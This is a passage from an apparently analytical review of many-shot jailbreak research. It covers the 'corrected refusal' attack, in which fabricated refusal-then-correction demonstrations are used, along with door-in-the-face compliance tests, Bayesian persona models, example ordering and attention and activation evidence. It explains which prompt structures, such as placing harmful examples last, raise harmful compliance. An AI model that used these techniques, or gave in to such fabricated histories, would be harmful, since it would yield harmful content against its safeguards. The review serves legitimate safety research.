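| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 16.3 | 32.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.0 | 4.7 | 13.5 | 36.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2 | 41.0 | 35.3 | 41.2 |
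| GPT-5 mini | 45.8 | 11.5 | 33.0 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.8 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 10.2 |

The technique raised compliance on four Claude models and lowered it on Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On all nine models, compliance was higher after a refusal of the larger version of the request than after an unrelated refusal, though on two of them the difference could be due to chance. Asking for less therefore seems to increase compliance, however the model reacts to having just refused.

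The effect of an unrelated, uncorrected refusal varied by model. It raised compliance by 16.8 points on Opus 5 and 10.7 on Opus 4.5, made no clear difference on Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5, and significantly lowered compliance on the other five models, by 11.8 to 30.5 points. Jordan suggests that on the Opus models, declining something extreme may make a modest question look reasonable by contrast.

These numbers are hard to interpret because the first request did not always produce a refusal. When Opus 5 received the large version of the same question, the judges scored only 57.5% of its replies as full refusals, and many of the rest already gave part or all of the ranking. Opus 5 then answered the small question 42.3% of the time after a full refusal, and at least 97% of the time after any other reply. The unrelated requests came from the same set of 60, so some of the 16.8-point gain may also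 come from conversations in which Opus 5 had refused little or nothing.

The measured effect of a refusal also depends on the baseline. Answering a harmless question first lowered compliance on every model, by 17.8 points on average. GPT-5 mini complied less after an unrelated refusal than when asked directly, but much more than after a harmless question. However, the unrelated refusal also changed the subject, while the harmless question stayed on topic. Jordan notes that a harmless question on an unrelated topic would separate the effect of the refusal from that of the change of subject, but the study did not include one.

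### Requests closer to harmful ones

In a second experiment, Jordan gave six of the models requests from public benchmarks that each model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Most benchmark refusals were to requests for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send, unlike an opinion about advertising agencies, which few people would call dangerous. The technique did not significantly increase compliance on any model. On Opus 5, compliance was 13.3 points lower than with a direct request, but with 30 requests and one conversation for each, that drop could be due to chance.

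In this experiment, the unrelated refusal answered a request from the same category, so the change of subject was smaller. This refusal lowered compliance on all five models that had at least 30 requests to test. On Opus 5, the drop was about 17 points, calculated by subtracting the published differences. An unrelated refusal had raised the same model's compliance with opinion questions by almost as much. A harmless first question had little effect here, so the extra turn in the conversation does not explain the drop.

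The request itself seems to matter more than the conversation before it. Jordan took 265 benchmark requests for usable content and had a model rewrite them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. In 263 cases, the model that had sometimes refused the original answered the new version every time. Jordan attributes this to a model's tendency to stay consistent with the reason it gave for refusing. A model that declined to rank agencies because it would be guessing can still offer a hedged opinion, but one that declined to write instructions has the same reason to refuse a smaller set of them.

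None of this tests a fabricated history. In Jordan's conversations, the model wrote a refusal that fitted the request, unlike the stock sentences in *PANDAS*. It offered an alternative in 90.1% of refusals on Opus 5 and 66.2% on Haiku 4.5. No series of compliant answers preceded the final request, and the user asked for less instead of complaining about the refusal. Jordan also excluded the clearly harmful benchmark requests from these conversations. The gain on Opus 5 shows that a refusal does not always make the next one more likely, but it is weak evidence that planting a refusal would help an attacker.

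### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the refusal and the correction message independently. A corrected refusal adds a refusal, a correction message and extra length together, and a refusal-only demonstration removes both the correction message and the answer.

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the parts, would separate them. Take the model that has learned not to give out recipes. Every altered demonstration would begin with the request for a pancake recipe and end with the recipe, and only the two turns in between would change:

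| Assistant's first reply | User says the reply fell short | User makes a neutral remark |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Refusal, then correction | Refusal, no correction |
| Says something harmless about pancakes | Correction without a refusal | Neither |

The replies in each column would have the same length, and so would the user's messages, so all four versions would have the same number of turns, amount of text and final answer. Plain demonstrations would be a fifth condition.

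Suppose the success rates in the top row are 50% with a correction and 44% without, and those in the bottom row are both 47%. The correction then adds six points after a refusal and nothing after a harmless reply. The difference between those two effects is the interaction:

interaction = [s(refusal, correction) − s(refusal, neutral)] − [s(harmless, correction) − s(harmless, neutral)]

where s is the success rate. In this invented case it is six points. The refusal on its own lowers success by three, as the experiments on defence would suggest, and the correction more than makes up for it. That would be good evidence that the model responds to the correction as a correction of the refusal.

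If both versions with a refusal beat both versions without one, and the user's message made no difference, the correction would be unnecessary, as the refusal-only test hinted. If the correction helped equally after a refusal and after a harmless reply, the refusal would be unnecessary, and the effect would look more like general pressure to satisfy the user. If all four versions did equally well and better than plain demonstrations, the extra turns or the extra text would explain the gain. If all five conditions came out the same, the gains in the first version of *PANDAS* were probably due to chance and to choosing the best placement.

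Matching the length matters because a longer prompt can raise success by itself. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, success rose sharply near 131,000 tokens. If a refusal and a correction together take 60 tokens, adding them to all 128 demonstrations makes the prompt 7,680 tokens longer, and near such a threshold the added length alone could change the result.

Two further conditions would settle the refusal-only question directly. Starting from an otherwise plain prompt, one would add a single exchange that ends in a refusal, and the other would add a harmless exchange of the same length. Testing several wordings of each would show whether the gap between the two refusal examples in *PANDAS* came from their format. Experimenters should also fix the position of the altered demonstrations in advance, because the order of examples can affect the result.

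The main practical obstacle is the number of requests. An interaction combines four success rates instead of two, which doubles the requests needed per condition, to almost 20,000 for an effect of two points. Researchers could reduce that number on open models by measuring the likelihood of harmful replies, as Anil and colleagues did.

The same design could compare invented refusals, as in *PANDAS*, with real ones, as in Jordan's study. The experimenters would collect the target model's own refusals and substitute them for the stock sentences in half of the prompts. If only the model's own refusals changed its later behaviour, results from real conversations would provide little evidence about fabricated ones. If both kinds had the same effect, the chat logs and the door-in-the-face results would be much more relevant to the attack.

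## What could the corrected refusal teach the model?

Ma and colleagues suggest that a corrected refusal might help an attack by marking refusal as a mistake or by strengthening the model's habit of following instructions. Two other explanations are also plausible. The extra text might help regardless of what it says, or the model might infer from the conversation what kind of assistant it is playing.

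| Explanation | Why compliance would rise | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The correction marks the refusal as an error to avoid | The gain disappears without the refusal or without the correction |
| Obedience | The correction adds pressure to follow instructions | A complaint about any poor reply helps, and so does praise |
| Filler | The prompt is longer, has more turns or looks more lifelike | Other text of the same length, or a refusal alone, works as well |
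| Character | The conversation is evidence about the assistant | The effect depends on the character, and simple imitation predicts another refusal |

More than one of these could be true at once.

### Refusing as a mistake

Ma and colleagues based the corrected refusal on research into harmless tasks, and they cite two papers that support the idea to different degrees.

Zhang, Madaan and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes*, had a model attempt a few practice questions, then showed it the correct answers to those it got wrong. The model explained its errors and wrote general principles for avoiding them. The final prompt contained the usual worked examples plus these principles, but not the mistakes. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 72.05% to 79.55% on DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic. Llama-2-chat-70B, an open model, did slightly worse with the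 principles, even when GPT-4 had written them.

Zhang and colleagues also reran an earlier method that does show wrong reasoning beside right reasoning. When they improved the code that extracts the final answer from the model's output, scores on one maths test shifted by more than ten points, and the method then did no better than ordinary examples. They concluded that the written principle is what matters. In a corrected refusal, the user complains about the reply without explaining why refusing was wrong. There is therefore no written principle, which makes this paper a poor precedent for the attack.

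The second precedent, Gao and Das's *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning* (2024), is closer. They took questions from a cooking forum and from Reddit, paired each question's most upvoted answer with its least upvoted one, labeled the two answers, and asked the model for a top-rated answer to a new question. On the Reddit questions, a GPT-4 judge gave ChatGPT an average score of 0.583 after two good examples and 0.654 after one good example paired with a bad one. Length does not explain the gain, because prompts of similar length gave better results when they included bad examples.

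The bad examples worked about as well when the model had written them itself without seeing any examples. Gao and Das suggest that such answers show the model's own habits, which the user wants it to drop. A corrected refusal has a similar structure, because a safety-trained model would normally refuse a harmful question.

Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, tested whether models need a mistake explained to learn from it. They gave seven models eight worked maths problems in one of three formats: the right answer alone, a wrong answer followed by the right one, or the same pair with an explanation of the error in between. The models then solved new problems, or marked and repaired existing answers. Pairs without an explanation beat explained pairs in 88% of the combinations of model, dataset and task, and beat right answers alone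 in 85%. The gains in solving new problems averaged less than two percentage points over either alternative.

This result supports the mistake explanation, because the correction message in *PANDAS* mostly labels the first reply as wrong rather than explaining why. It also suggests that the message's exact wording should matter little, as long as it marks the first reply as wrong.

But the refusals in the attack are invented, and invented mistakes can make a model do worse. In *Learning from Mistakes via Cooperative Study Assistant for Large Language Models*, Wang and Li (2023) picked a wrong option at random from a multiple-choice question and presented it to the model as a mistake. Accuracy usually fell, even though ruling out a wrong option should make a question easier. When the prompt included a model's real mistakes on similar questions, accuracy rose by 1.5 to 6.6 points in five of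 six comparisons and fell by 4.5 points in the sixth.

Wang and Li conclude that invented mistakes do not expose a model's actual weaknesses. Their comparison is not clean, because the invented mistakes concerned the question being asked and the real ones concerned other questions. If they are right, though, refusals in the target model's own words should help an attacker more than stock refusals.

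This research differs most from the attack in that its harmless prompts include instructions for using the mistakes. Gao and Das ask for a top-rated answer, and Alazraki and colleagues tell the model to apply what it has learned. The attack ends with an ordinary request, so the model has to infer that the correction still applies. Another difference is that training already favors correct answers to maths problems, whereas safety training favors the refusal that the attack presents as a mistake. A model could therefore be good at learning from its arithmetic errors and still not treat refusing as an error.

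### Obedience against safety

Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that many attacks work by making these aims conflict, which they call competing objectives. In such an attack, the model can avoid a harmful answer only by giving a reply that the rest of its training strongly discourages.

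One of their attacks tells the model to begin its reply with words that a refusal would rarely follow. Another sets style rules that exclude the usual phrasing of a refusal. To test whether the content mattered, they replaced the required opening with a neutral greeting, and GPT-4 stopped producing the harmful answers. When they reversed the style rules, GPT-4 gave no harmful answer to any of their 32 test requests. The reversed rules had the same format as the originals, so adding a list of rules does not by itself explain the attack's success.

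Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt assumed an attacker who could not alter the conversation history. Ma and colleagues extend the argument to fabricated histories. They argue that a long run of compliant answers puts the model under the same pressure without any explicit instruction, because each one makes the pattern harder to break. Praise and correction would both add to that pressure.

If the obedience explanation is right, the refusal only gives the invented user something to complain about, and a complaint about a vague or badly formatted reply should work roughly as well. The pressure should also affect harmless requests, such as by making the model stick more closely to an awkward word limit. The explanation fits the results for praise, which involves no mistake but still raised success more than corrected refusals did in the first version of *PANDAS*.

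The direct evidence for it is a measurement of attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each earlier token as it processes a new one. Ma and colleagues measured how much the model attended to earlier demonstrations as it processed each one in a 32-shot prompt. When they added a refusal and a correction to the first demonstration, this attention rose sharply in the second and then tapered off.

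Part of that rise may come from how they divided the prompt. They counted the question and the refusal as the first demonstration, and the correction and the answer as the second. An answer naturally draws on its question, which this division put in a different demonstration. Attention to earlier text is also a poor measure of obedience, since a model has to attend to an instruction in order to refuse it.

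### Extra text and realism

Ma and colleagues did not compare corrected refusals with other text of the same length, but Alazraki and colleagues made a similar comparison for maths. They increased the number of right-answer examples from eight to fourteen, so that the prompt was about as long as one with eight pairs of wrong and right answers. The pairs still did better in more than 80% of cases, even though the fourteen-example prompt contained six more problems. Wrong answers can therefore help in a way that added length does not. But length may matter more in jailbreaking than in maths, so this result doesn't rule out the filler explanation for the attack.

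A more speculative version of the same idea is that a refusal makes the conversation more realistic. Real conversations with a safety-trained model rarely look like one in which an assistant answers a hundred harmful questions without refusing once. Including a refusal might make the conversation look more authentic, and the rest of it might then influence the model more. This would explain the tentative evidence that an uncorrected refusal also increases harmful compliance, particularly when its format matches the other demonstrations.

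If the refusal works by making the conversation more believable, refusals in the model's own words should work best. The mistake explanation predicts the same result, so testing this could not separate the two. The factorial experiment described earlier could, because its neutral remark should remove the gain if the refusal works as a marked mistake, but not if it only adds realism.

### What kind of assistant is this?

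A model trained on text by many people can predict it better by inferring who is speaking. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics that persist across a speaker's documents, such as values and style. Persona and situation together predict behaviour, so one persona can write formally at work and casually to friends. Likewise, an assistant that refuses at first and gives in when challenged can have a single, consistent persona.

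Marks, Lindsey and Olah applied this idea to chat models in 2026 and called their account the persona selection model. As *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises it, a model first learns to simulate many people, fictional characters and AIs, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *R²A* (2026) says that the persona a model expresses results from both that training and the conversation. A fabricated history could therefore move the model away from its usual character.

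*PICLe* (2024) formalizes this by treating a model as a weighted mixture of personas. The mixture of one harmful and one safe model, used earlier to explain refusal examples, is the simplest case. The idea that examples change the weights goes back to Xie, Liang and Raghunathan's *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They argued that a model learns to infer the hidden concept behind a document because this helps it predict what comes next. Examples in a prompt then serve as evidence about that concept.

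Bayes' rule says how much each piece of evidence should count. It starts with a prior, the probability of each type of assistant before any examples, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability that such an assistant would behave as shown:

P(type | examples) ∝ P(type) × P(example 1 | type) × … × P(example k | type)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the results are scaled to add up to one. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) applies this formula to safety prompts. It assumes that the examples are independent once the type is known, so their order makes no difference. But Xie and colleagues found that order mattered even in small models trained on artificial text.

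Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a Bayesian formula on Llama-3.1-8B, the same model on which Ma and colleagues tested corrected refusals separately. Their prompts contained up to 128 yes-or-no exchanges in which the assistant answered like, for example, a narcissist or a psychopath. For N such examples, the formula is

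log odds of the persona = b + γ · N^(1−α)

Here b is the starting log odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α makes each further example count for less. For example, if b is −4 and both γ and α are 0.5, the persona becomes more likely than not after 64 examples. The full formula also covers direct changes to the model's internal activity. Its predictions on held-out data had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

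That strongly supports treating examples as accumulating evidence, at least when they all support the same conclusion. But the formula describes average behaviour, so its fit doesn't show how the model arrives at its answers. The formula also allows only two types of assistant, one that has the persona and one that doesn't. An assistant that refuses and then gives in is neither, so a calculation for corrected refusals needs at least three types.

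### A worked example

Suppose that the assistant in a conversation is one of three types. A firm assistant almost always refuses and keeps refusing, a yielding one refuses until the user corrects it, and a compliant one answers at once. These numbers are invented:

| Type | Prior | Probability of answering at once | Probability of refusing, then answering when corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
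| Yielding | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Compliant | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

With no demonstrations, the chance of an immediate answer is

0.90 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.032

or 3.2%. Now add one plain demonstration. Multiplying each prior by the probability of answering at once gives 0.009 for firm, 0.004 for yielding and 0.019 for compliant. Scaled to add up to one, these become 28%, 12.5% and 59%. The assistant is now most likely compliant, and the chance that it answers the next request at once is about 57%.

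With a corrected refusal, the products are instead 0.018, 0.072 and 0.0006, which scale to 20% firm, 79% yielding and 0.7% compliant. Yielding assistants rarely answer at once, so the chance of an immediate answer is only about 5%, barely higher than with no demonstration. The chance that the assistant would refuse the next request and then answer when corrected rises much more, from 9% to 72%. But in the attack, nobody sends that correction, and only the first reply counts.

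If the model simply imitates the demonstrations, an attacker therefore has no reason to add corrected refusals. Two plain demonstrations bring the chance of an immediate answer to 94%, and changing one of them into a corrected refusal lowers it to 17%. In a 32-shot prompt, changing one demonstration would make almost no difference, because the other 31 are overwhelming evidence of a compliant assistant. Changing all 32 would reduce the chance from about 95% to 5%.

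Ma and colleagues tried both these placements but reported only the best-performing one, so their results would not show a collapse in another.

### Imitating the exchange or learning from it

In this model, a corrected refusal can raise compliance on the first reply only if there is a fourth type of assistant. This type refuses the first harmful request, accepts the user's complaint, and then answers later requests without waiting for another complaint.

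An assistant that imitates the corrected exchange reproduces the whole sequence, including the opening refusal, while one that learns from it applies the correction to a different request and answers without refusing first. If the experimenters corrected every refusal, both assistants would end up answering, so the experimenters would need to compare first replies to tell imitation from learning.

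Suppose that half of the 0.08 prior for yielding assistants belongs to the fourth type. This type behaves exactly like a yielding assistant until someone corrects it. After that, with probability 0.90 it answers at once, and with probability 0.08 it refuses until corrected again. The order of the demonstrations now matters, because this assistant's behaviour depends on whether someone has already corrected it. The table gives the chance of an immediate answer to the next request.

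| Demonstrations | Three types | Four types |
|---|---|---|
| One plain | 57% | 57% |
| One corrected refusal | 5% | 39% |
| Two plain | 94% | 94% |
| Plain, then corrected refusal | 17% | 52% |
| Corrected refusal, then plain | 17% | 85% |
| Two corrected refusals | 5% | 12% |

A single corrected refusal doesn't show whether the assistant is yielding or has learned, since both types behave identically up to that point. The 39% therefore depends heavily on the invented prior. The next demonstration is more informative, because an immediate answer suggests that the correction lasted, while another refusal suggests that it didn't. If the model learns in this way, one corrected refusal near the start, followed by plain demonstrations, should work much better than correcting the assistant every time.

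Even with the fourth type, no combination in the table beats the same number of plain demonstrations. A single corrected refusal would beat a single plain demonstration only if more than about three-quarters of the 0.08 came from assistants that carry the correction forward. A real gain over plain demonstrations would therefore mean either that the model assigns a high probability to corrections lasting, or that one of the other explanations is right. Such a gain would be evidence against simple imitation, but it would not show which alternative was correct.

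Evidence from harmless tasks suggests that models sometimes imitate text they are supposed to learn from. Wang and Li gave models written guidelines drawn from earlier mistakes. When they put ten guidelines in the prompt without checking their relevance, accuracy on a test of social bias fell to zero because the model treated the guidelines as examples and wrote more of them instead of answering the question.

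A model can apply an earlier correction to a new case, at least with help. Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Repair*, trained a model to fix lists of steps for everyday tasks by using general feedback, such as the advice to get into a car before driving it. They tested it on 72 lists that repeated earlier errors in new wording or a new setting. Without feedback, it produced exactly the right repair 6.9% of the time. Feedback saved from the earlier errors raised this to 16.7%, and the correct feedback for each list raised it to 22.2%, so the saved feedback provided almost two-thirds of the possible gain. But the model had been trained to use feedback, and a separate program searched for a relevant comment and attached it to each new list. A model shown a corrected refusal has neither form of help and must connect the correction to a new request itself.

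## What do experiments show that models learn from such examples?

A prompt full of invented answers to harmful questions could teach a model either that this assistant does whatever users ask or that it answers harmful questions in particular. Dai and Patel separated these two possibilities by mixing harmful exchanges with ordinary ones, in which a user asks something innocent and the assistant helps. Explanations for corrected refusals rely on assumptions about what the surrounding examples teach, and the study is good evidence on those assumptions. It did not test corrected refusals themselves, because its prompts contained no refusals or correction messages.

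### Harmless and harmful examples

Dai and Patel compared three hypotheses about which examples affect the response to a later harmful request:

- **Total count:** every example of compliance counts equally, whatever the question was.
- **Harmful count:** only harmful examples count, because the model already answers harmless questions and learns nothing from seeing it done.
- **Joint count:** both kinds count, but differently. Harmless examples may raise harmful compliance (amplification) or lower it (dilution).

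The researchers used 1,404 harmful requests from three benchmarks and ran each twice with different examples. To test the first hypothesis, they kept the number of examples fixed and changed only the share that were harmful. If only the total mattered, compliance would stay level. On three of the four models, it varied far more than chance would explain at every prompt size from 4 to 128 examples. On the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, the differences were tiny, and with one set of harmless examples they were not statistically significant at any prompt size.

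To choose between the other two hypotheses, they fixed the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones. They then fitted a logistic regression, which models the log odds of compliance:

log[P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁ · log(N_harmful + 1) + β₂ · log(N_harmless + 1)

P is the probability that the model complies, and each N is a number of examples. A β₂ of zero supports the harmful-count hypothesis, a positive value means amplification, and a negative value means dilution. The last column below shows what each coefficient implies if compliance starts at 50% and the prompt gains 32 harmless examples (using natural logarithms).

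| Model | β₂ | Compliance after adding 32 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | 35% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | 33% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 (not significant) | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 53% |

The 50% is only a common starting point. Without examples, GPT-OSS-20B complied with 10.3% of the requests, and its coefficient implies a rise from there to about 11%.

The harmless examples behind these coefficients came from general conversations. Dai and Patel also repeated the first test with harmless questions that sound risky, and with rewrites that kept a harmful question's sentence structure but asked for something harmless, such as how to build a PC. The trends were the same, so differences in topic or style probably do not explain why the two kinds of example have different effects.

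These results count against the simplest form of the filler explanation, that a longer prompt with more turns is enough to raise compliance. Each harmless example added two turns and as many as 2,000 characters, yet compliance fell on two models and barely changed on the others. Length may still matter in much longer prompts, because Kim and colleagues saw success jump at 131,000 tokens and the largest prompts here were probably well short of that.

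Harmless examples hindered the attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the only model on which anyone has tested corrected refusals separately. This also counts against a broad version of the obedience explanation, in which every example of an assistant doing as it is told adds to the pressure to comply, because harmless examples should then have helped the attack. The result is still consistent with a narrower version, in which only obedience to harmful requests adds pressure.

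The character explanation fits the results better, but it needs an extra assumption. A safe assistant and a harmful one would both explain how to build a PC, so seeing such an answer should hardly change the odds between them. That matches the result on OLMo, but not the drop in compliance on Llama and Gemma. To explain the drop, Dai and Patel suggest that ordinary helpfulness reinforces the persona of a "helpful and harmless" assistant. Another possibility is that harmless examples merely distract the model from the harmful ones. Distraction should only bring compliance back towards its level with no examples, which was 33.8% on Llama. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, Llama's compliance was 10.5 points below that level, which favours the persona account.

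Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that accept both images and text, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They treat each example as evidence for a safe or a harmful mode, much like the mixture formula used earlier for refusals. With eight examples in the prompt, attacks on every model succeeded more often as the share of harmful examples rose. That alone does not show that safe examples protect the model, because a lower share also means fewer harmful examples. But their tables also include results for four harmful examples with and without four safe ones. Adding the safe examples lowered the success rate in all 21 combinations of model and attack type, by 5.5 points on average, though by only 0.6 points for text attacks on GPT-5.4.

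Their category of safe examples includes refusals, so this is weaker evidence about harmless compliance than Dai and Patel's. They also used a search program to alter the harmful inputs and make them more effective. They used at most 12 examples and no correction messages.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether two modes are enough. They recorded the internal state of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, under different mixes of examples and fitted one to four clusters to the recordings. Two clusters gave the best balance between fit and simplicity. This is compatible with the earlier argument that corrected refusals need at least three types of assistant, because the prompts contained no corrections, so a type that complies only when corrected could hardly show up.

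### The effect of training

OLMo's developers published versions of the model from several stages of training, so Dai and Patel could see at which stage harmless examples stopped raising compliance. In the first version, which had learned to imitate sample replies through supervised fine-tuning, β₂ was +0.092, enough for 32 harmless examples to raise compliance from 50% to about 58%. The next stage, direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the better one. After it, β₂ was −0.011 and no longer significant, and a final round of reinforcement learning barely changed it.

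The broad obedience explanation therefore fits a model trained only to imitate good replies, but not one also trained to prefer some replies over others. This evidence comes from one model family, and the change in behaviour does not show what changed inside the model. Still, Llama-3.1-8B also had both kinds of training, so broad obedience is unlikely to explain any harmful compliance that corrected refusals added in that model.

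### The order of the examples

Dai and Patel next took 32 harmless and 32 harmful examples and changed only their order. Compliance was highest when the harmful examples came last, just before the real request. It was lower when the two kinds alternated or appeared in random order, and lowest when the harmful ones came first or in the middle. Putting the harmful examples last instead of first raised compliance by about 35 percentage points on Gemma, 19 on Llama and 13 on OLMo. On GPT-OSS-20B, order made almost no difference.

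The ranking was less consistent with other mixes. When three-quarters of the examples were harmful, alternating them with the rest gave 72.5% compliance on Gemma, slightly more than the 68.3% from putting the harmful ones last. The alternating order also places harmful examples near the end.

Ma and colleagues shuffled the demonstrations in 30 successful prompts made entirely of plain demonstrations, and most of the prompts still worked on Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. This result is compatible with the previous finding, although it looks like the opposite. When every demonstration is harmful, the last few are harmful in any order. A corrected refusal differs from the demonstrations around it, so its position could still matter.

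A recency effect this large is a problem for the simplest Bayesian account of character, which treats examples as independent pieces of evidence whose order doesn't matter. The account could be repaired by giving older evidence less weight, or by adding the fourth type of assistant from the worked example, which changes its behaviour after a correction. Both repairs predict that a corrected refusal followed by a plain demonstration will work better than the reverse order, so finding that pattern would not show that the model had learned from the correction. A better test would keep the corrected refusal at a fixed distance from the real request and compare its effect with that of a neutral exchange in the same position.

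### Copying a format without complying

A model can also pick up the format of the examples without their content. Dai and Patel began every example answer with the same few words, either a neutral label or a cheerful offer to help, and counted how often the model's reply began the same way.

With equal numbers of harmless and harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B copied the neutral label in 86.9% of its refusals and the cheerful opening in 51.5%, so it could start a reply in the demonstrated style and still decline. Gemma-4-31B used the cheerful opening in 52.1% of its compliant replies but only 0.1% of its refusals. In Gemma, refusing seems to override the format set by the examples.

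Simple imitation therefore involves at least two processes. A model may copy the wording of an exchange without complying, or comply without copying the wording. This weakens the prediction that a model imitating a corrected refusal must first refuse, because it could learn to comply without copying the pattern of turns. Researchers also cannot infer compliance from a reply's opening words, especially with Llama.

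The cheerful opening also affected compliance, raising it by 9 to 16 points on Llama and OLMo but lowering it by 19 to 23 points on Gemma. Dai and Patel suggest that the phrase may make Gemma more cautious or disrupt the format it normally uses when it complies. These few stock words have no harmful content, yet they changed compliance more than corrected refusals ever did on their own. Corrected refusals also add stock words, so a small gain on Llama does not reliably predict their effect on Gemma.

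### Where the model's attention goes

The experiments so far measure replies, but Ma and colleagues offered attention measurements from inside Llama-3.1-8B as support for the obedience explanation. As a model processes a token, each of its attention heads divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it. The researchers averaged these weights across all heads and layers, then divided a 32-shot prompt into segments, roughly one per demonstration.

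Their reference score is the share of attention that a segment gives to all earlier segments:

R_i = 1 − S_ii

Here S_ii is the average share of attention that goes from the tokens in segment i to their own segment. Suppose 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the attention from the second segment's four tokens goes to the first segment. The reference score is the average, 0.4, and S_ii is the remaining 0.6.

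In the plain prompt, the score rose with each demonstration and levelled off at around the 24th. Ma and colleagues suggest that this may explain why extra demonstrations help at first and then stop helping. But the score would rise in much the same way if the model spread its attention evenly over everything it had read, because later segments have more text behind them. With segments of equal length, even attention gives a score of about

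R_i ≈ (i − 1) · ln[i / (i − 1)]

The value is 0.69 for the second segment, 0.81 for the third and 0.98 for the 24th. A rise followed by a plateau is therefore not evidence that a pattern of compliance is developing.

Comparing the prompts with each other is more informative. The jump in attention after a corrected refusal, mentioned earlier, was a rise in this score, and a little of that rise remained in later demonstrations. Adding praise after every demonstration raised the score throughout the prompt and into the real request.

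The pancake example shows how part of that jump could come from counting the answer in a different segment from its question. Suppose that in an ordinary demonstration, the recipe's tokens give 40% of their attention to the question, 40% to the recipe itself and 20% to earlier demonstrations. They then contribute 0.2 to the reference score. If a correction separates the recipe from its question, the tokens might give 40% to the question, 40% to the recipe and 20% to the correction. The question now counts as earlier text, so their contribution doubles to 0.4, even though they give the question the same share of attention as before.

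The correction message adds to this, because all ten wordings that Ma and colleagues used refer to an earlier reply or question, and a model can hardly process a complaint about the last answer without attending to it. The reference score would also rise if the user were complaining about a vague pancake recipe, where safety training plays no part, so the rise alone cannot show that instruction-following is overriding safety. Running the harmless version, and counting all four parts of the exchange as one segment, would show how much of the rise remains to be explained.

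Even if the rise in attention held up under those checks, it would not show that attention to the corrected refusal caused the harmful compliance. An average over more than a thousand heads can hide a large change in a few of them, and a high attention weight shows that information was available to the model, but not how that information affected the reply. To test for a cause, researchers would have to block attention from the real request to the corrected refusal and see whether harmful compliance fell. Without that test, the attention analysis fits the obedience and mistake explanations equally well, since a model would also have to attend to a refusal to treat it as an error.

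### Drift inside the model

Chen and colleagues examined how models represent a single harmful request, rather than the examples before it. A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 plain demonstrations before the request and recorded the activations at its end, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

To make these lists comparable, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most. They applied it to a separate set of harmful and harmless prompts and kept two directions, giving a two-dimensional map with a harmful region and a harmless one. The request, whose wording stayed the same throughout, lay in the harmful region after one demonstration. It moved further towards the harmless region with each increase in the number of demonstrations, and after 16 it lay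 entirely on the harmless side.

This suggests that harmful examples have a gradual, cumulative effect, as the power law for many-shot jailbreaking also implies. The meaning of the movement is less clear. Safety-trained models refuse harmful requests, so a map that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones may equally separate refusing from answering. The movement could therefore mean that the model gradually stops detecting that the request is harmful, or that it still detects the harm but becomes more likely to answer anyway. The obedience explanation requires the second interpretation, because a model that detects no harm in a request has no conflict to resolve.

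A two-dimensional plot of a model's activations can also mislead. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied a different attack in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They found that the two plotted directions captured only 6.7% of the variation in Llama-3-8B's activations, and that harmful and harmless text barely separated. They therefore trained classifiers on all 4,096 values in each activation vector. The classifier for Llama-3-8B correctly labeled 99.7% of new single exchanges.

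They applied the classifiers to five successful attacks, each a conversation that began with innocent questions and slowly escalated. They kept the final harmful reply fixed and varied how much of the conversation came before it. The more turns the model was given, the fewer of the reply's tokens the classifier labelled harmful, and the largest drop was usually between one turn and two. This supports the general finding that earlier turns change how a model represents the same text, and it doesn't rely on a two-dimensional map of those representations.

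A weakness of both studies is that they derived their measure of harmful text from isolated prompts or exchanges, then applied it to text deep inside a conversation. Any long conversation might move the activations. The obvious control is to put 16 harmless demonstrations before the same harmful request, but Chen and colleagues did not report one. Dai and Patel's results on Llama-3.1-8B suggest that, if the drift raises compliance, harmless examples should leave the request's activations where they were or move them in the opposite direction.

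### Is the prompt a kind of training?

Chen and colleagues explain the drift by comparing the prompt to fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. Fine-tuning usually works by gradient descent. For each example, the software calculates which small change to the weights would make the desired answer more likely, then changes the weights in that direction. Their claim is that reading N harmful demonstrations shifts the model's activations much as one small step of training on those demonstrations would:

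ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η / N) · Σ ∇Z(x) · ∇L(example i)

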